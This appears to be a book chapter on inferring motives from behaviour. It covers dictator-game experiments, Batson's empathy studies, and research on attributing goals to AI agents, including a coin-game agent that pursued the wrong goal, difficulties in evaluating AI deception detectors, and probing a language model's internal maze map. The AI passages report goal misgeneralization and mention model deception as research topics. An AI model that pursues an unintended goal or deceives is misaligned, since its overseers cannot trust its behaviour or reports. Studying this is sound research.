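| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| May take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The formulas that fit the £4 gift do not predict the fall from 71 to 10 per cent. The pair has $15 in total. A giver concerned for the stranger, with the weight on that concern still at 0.4, would leave the other student with $6, which takes a gift of $1. A giver who dislikes inequality would leave a gap of $2, which takes a gift of $1.50. Both gifts remain the best choice when taking is allowed, since someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should like taking $1 even less. The fall therefore counts against both explanations, at least if the motives are fixed tastes for certain outcomes. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*,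 had independently found that people's generosity could reverse when they were able to take.

Concern for appearances and obedience to a norm both remain possible explanations. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when it is the meanest option, but fairly decent when the person could have taken $5. List suggests that the available choices affect both which norm people think applies and what a choice signals. In the version with earned money, two thirds of the students neither gave nor took, although the possible outcomes were the same as before. This fits a norm against taking what others have worked for.

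Andreoni and Bernheim designed an experiment to separate the wish to look fair from adherence to a norm of sharing. According to Cooper and Kagel, they gave people $20 to divide with a stranger, but a random device sometimes made the choice instead and passed the stranger a fixed sum, either $0 or $1. Only the giver knew whether the device had decided. A giver who cares about the stranger or believes in sharing has no reason to change her gift because of this, but one who wants to look fair can pass exactly the fixed sum and let the stranger blame the device. Choices clustered at that sum, as Andreoni and Bernheim had predicted, and a norm about decent gifts would hardly explain a cluster at $1 out of $20.

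A motive that was not on the original list may also matter. A person who has just received money and instructions for passing it on may give because she thinks the experimenter expects it. Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, whose work Cooper and Kagel also describe, gave people 7 Swiss francs to divide, and the median gift was 41 per cent. When people could instead spend the money on a lottery ticket worth less than its price, the median gift fell to zero and half of them bought the ticket. Only 26 per cent bought it when there was nobody to give to. A poor lottery seems unlikely to make people care less about a stranger, but it does give them something else to do with the money.

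### Choosing not to know

The third change comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the design. In the open version, participants chose between option A, $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, and option B, $5 each. Seventy-four per cent chose B.

In the hidden version, A still paid her $6 and B still paid her $5, but a coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payoffs were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A gave the stranger $5 and B only $1. She could find out by clicking a button, which was free, and the stranger would not learn whether she had clicked. Fourteen of the 32 people did not click, and 12 of those 14 chose A. Among people whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, the share who chose B fell to 37 per cent.

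Someone who cares about the stranger should click. If they give the stranger's money a weight of 0.4, they score 5.3 on average by looking and then taking the better option, and 4.3 by taking A blindly. Someone who dislikes inequality should click too, so the result seems to weaken the case for both motives. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people in the open version are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Spiekermann suggests that people may instead follow a norm that requires a sacrifice only when they are certain of its effect. They would then be sincerely fair, but by a less strict rule than the experimenters assumed.

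Dana and his co-authors also tried a version with two givers. Each giver chose between $5 for each of the three people and an unequal split of $6 for each giver and $1 for the stranger. The unequal split went ahead only if both givers chose it. Sixty-five per cent of these givers chose it, compared with 26 per cent of people who decided alone. The researchers took this as a sign that sharing responsibility makes selfishness easier.

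Dislike of inequality predicts almost the same figures. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a giver who decides alone scores 6 − 5β for the unequal split, so she refuses it if β is above 0.2. With a second giver who is equally well off, the penalty is averaged over two people, so she scores 6 − 2.5β and refuses only if β is above 0.4. In the distribution of β that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999, 30 per cent of people are below the first threshold and 60 per cent are below the second. The experiment changed behaviour a great deal, but it cannot distinguish an excuse from a dislike of inequality because both predict the change.

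### How well the result has held up

Clicking a button takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people may judge someone less harshly for not asking than for refusing to know. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences. Participants had to open one of two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that did not, and the experimenters could not tell who had opened which. The share of fair choices still fell from 78 to 22 per cent when interests conflicted, though the experiment had only 54 participants, half of them receivers.

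Many later studies have replicated the finding. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided the information. Unselfish choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found an avoidance rate of 45 per cent across 14 articles that used the original game, almost the same as the first result. But the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and small changes to the screen or the wording could have large effects.

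We can't tell why people avoid the information just from seeing that they do. The usual explanation is that they stay ignorant to protect their image. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) tested this with a control condition in which the game was the same, except that the money the chooser would have received went to a third person. She gained nothing from either option, so she had no selfishness to excuse. If people stay ignorant only to protect their image, nobody should stay ignorant in this condition.

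In the first of four studies, 67 per cent avoided the information when their own money was at stake and 55 per cent did so when it was not. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, the figures were 62 and 41 per cent. Exley and Kessler calculate that concern for one's image explains at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance, depending on the study. Laziness, inattention and confusion probably explain much of the rest. In a version where nobody's interests conflicted, avoidance fell from 47 to 25 per cent when people had to say explicitly whether they wanted the information.

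Their control would also remove any need to escape a norm, so the 19 to 34 per cent may include people who wanted an excuse not to obey one. More importantly, the study weakens the original result as evidence that people don't care about the stranger. Once a person has failed to click, A and B are equally likely to be the option that helps the stranger, and A pays her $1 more, so even someone who cares a good deal about strangers would choose A. An inattentive altruist and a calculating egoist therefore behave alike in this game. The exit experiment is better evidence about motives because the two would respond differently to an offer of $9 to leave.

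### Helping Elaine

Psychologists have used the same method on the older question of whether people ever help others for the others' sake. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a person may help only to make herself feel better. The social psychologist Daniel Batson saw that the two motives lead to different behaviour when there is an easier way to stop feeling bad.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch what they believed was a live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two of the ten planned rounds, she plainly appeared to be suffering, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the women knew that they could leave at that point even if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching if they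 refused. The experimenters also varied how much the women were likely to feel for Elaine by showing them a questionnaire in which her values and interests were either like or unlike their own.

| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant | 91% | 82% |

A woman who only wants to stop feeling upset should leave if she can, because leaving is easier for her than taking the shocks. The women who had little in common with Elaine behaved this way. Those who resembled her helped just as readily when they could leave as when they couldn't, which suggests that they wanted to end her suffering and not just their own discomfort.

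Critics proposed other selfish motives. Leaving may not end a woman's distress, because she may go on thinking about Elaine. She may also help because she wants to avoid guilt or enjoy the feeling of having helped. Researchers could test each proposal with another experiment. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) led some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, and those who felt empathy still helped. Batson and colleagues (1988) arranged for someone's problem to disappear before the participant could help. Participants who felt empathy were as pleased as if they had solved it themselves. If they had wanted the satisfaction of helping, they should have been less pleased.

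Not every result supported Batson's view. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They told some participants that a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so helping could not improve it, and these participants helped less. Batson and colleagues (1989) then told some people they were about to see a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Among participants who felt empathy, those expecting this mood boost helped as often as those who weren't.

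### Can elimination ever finish?

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson accepted that Batson had refuted some selfish explanations, but denied that he had refuted them all, because someone can always propose another selfish motive that fits the results so far. Critics of maximisation models make the same valid but limited objection to added objectives.

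It does not follow that the experiments are worthless. Suppose someone starts by giving a 20 per cent chance to the idea that the women who felt for Elaine wanted to help her for her own sake, 40 per cent to a wish to end their own distress, and 40 per cent to all other selfish motives together, including those nobody has thought of. The first experiment has a result that was 80 per cent likely if they wanted to help her and 20 per cent likely if they wanted to end their distress. For the other selfish motives it was 50 per cent likely, since some of them imply it and some do not. Three more experiments follow, each with a result that was 80 per cent likely under altruism and 50 per cent likely otherwise. The probability of altruism is then

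0.2 × 0.8⁴ / (0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.4 × 0.5⁴) = 0.70

The numbers are invented, but they show how altruism can become more probable without anyone listing every rival explanation. It does so because it predicted all four results, while selfishness in general did not predict any particular result. A critic can now construct a selfish motive that would have predicted all four, but that motive was only a small part of the original 40 per cent.

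If a selfish motive led to the same acts as altruism in every possible situation, no experiment on behaviour could lower its probability relative to altruism. But most of the selfish motives that critics actually proposed can be tested, because they are desires for something definite, such as relief or a better mood, that an experimenter could offer the helper by some means other than helping.

### The agent that ran past the coin

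A researcher who builds an artificial agent can change the agent as well as its situation. She can train a second copy under different conditions, run either copy from the same starting point as often as she likes, and examine the numbers inside each one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives an early example. The researchers trained an agent on a platform game and rewarded it only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

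The researchers had chosen the reward themselves, but it did not describe what the agent had learned to pursue. They then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels, and these agents missed it much less often. The test with the moved coin is strong evidence that the first agent's goal was not the coin, but it does not show exactly what the goal was. The agent might have been heading for the final wall or simply moving right, and the researchers would have to change the level again to tell which.

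### Why language models are harder

The game-playing agent had one narrow task. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why attributing goals to language models is harder. They share Dennett's view of beliefs and goals. An observer can often work out what an agent believes, wants or does from the other two. Animals probably want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can use their behaviour to infer their beliefs. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

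Changing the situation is also less informative. Altering the description in a model's prompt, the obvious way to test it, may change what the model believes, or the model may treat the new description as an instruction to play a part. A difference in behaviour could then have explanations other than the goal under test. A model that only converses also has few ways to act besides producing text. People sometimes reveal a lie by acting against their words, but when a model makes two contradictory statements, it is unclear which expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that take actions, such as coding agents, may be easier to study for this reason.

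### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids and then looked inside it for its beliefs. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. The researchers gave it a text map of a square grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and it had to reach the goal by moving up, down, left or right one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

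The researchers first checked how often the model made a best possible move. In the tests they later used to study its beliefs, it did so 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It never made a wrong move on open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes. A wrong move might mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or only that it could not find the way. The researchers had also wanted to hide parts of the grid, but they dropped this plan because even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends. They could not have distinguished such failures of ability from a failure to pursue the goal.

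### Mirrors and useless keys

The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes should make no difference to a model whose objective is to reach the goal square, but an agent that had learned to head one way, like the one in the coin game, would do badly on many of the altered grids. The researchers found no statistically significant change on any measure. This is good evidence against a simple preference for some direction or corner, though the test could have missed small effects.

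Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in an identical grid without the key.

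Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. Falsely believing that it might need a key later would also explain the model's moves. The experiment shows that something besides the shortest route affects those moves. To find out whether that is a second goal or a false belief, the researchers could state in the instructions that there is no door and see whether the detours stop.

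### Reading the map inside the model

To study the model's beliefs, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was on a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 76 per cent on grids of 11 by 11. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals was right 39 per cent of the time on the same grids, so the activity contained the information but not in a simple form.

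On the resulting map, the probe usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Its best estimate of either position was off by less than two steps on average.

The researchers used these maps to reconsider the model's mistakes. A person who walks the wrong way because she has misread a map is still trying to reach her destination. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were best moves on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

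This is reasonable but not yet strong evidence. A square on open floor often has two best moves out of four, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make some wrong moves look right. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than the recovered map at every grid size, which is odd if the map shows what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they had reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions may also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

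Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves together. The best probe got the first move right 42 per cent of the time from the activity before reasoning and 66 per cent from the activity after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because paths often continue in one direction. After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but the map and the later moves were harder. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from a broad picture of the grid to the step it is about to take.

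A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model uses the stored position to choose its moves, it should move as though the position had changed. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it output its move. The researchers had therefore found a rough map that often agrees with the model's behaviour, but had not shown that the map guides that behaviour.
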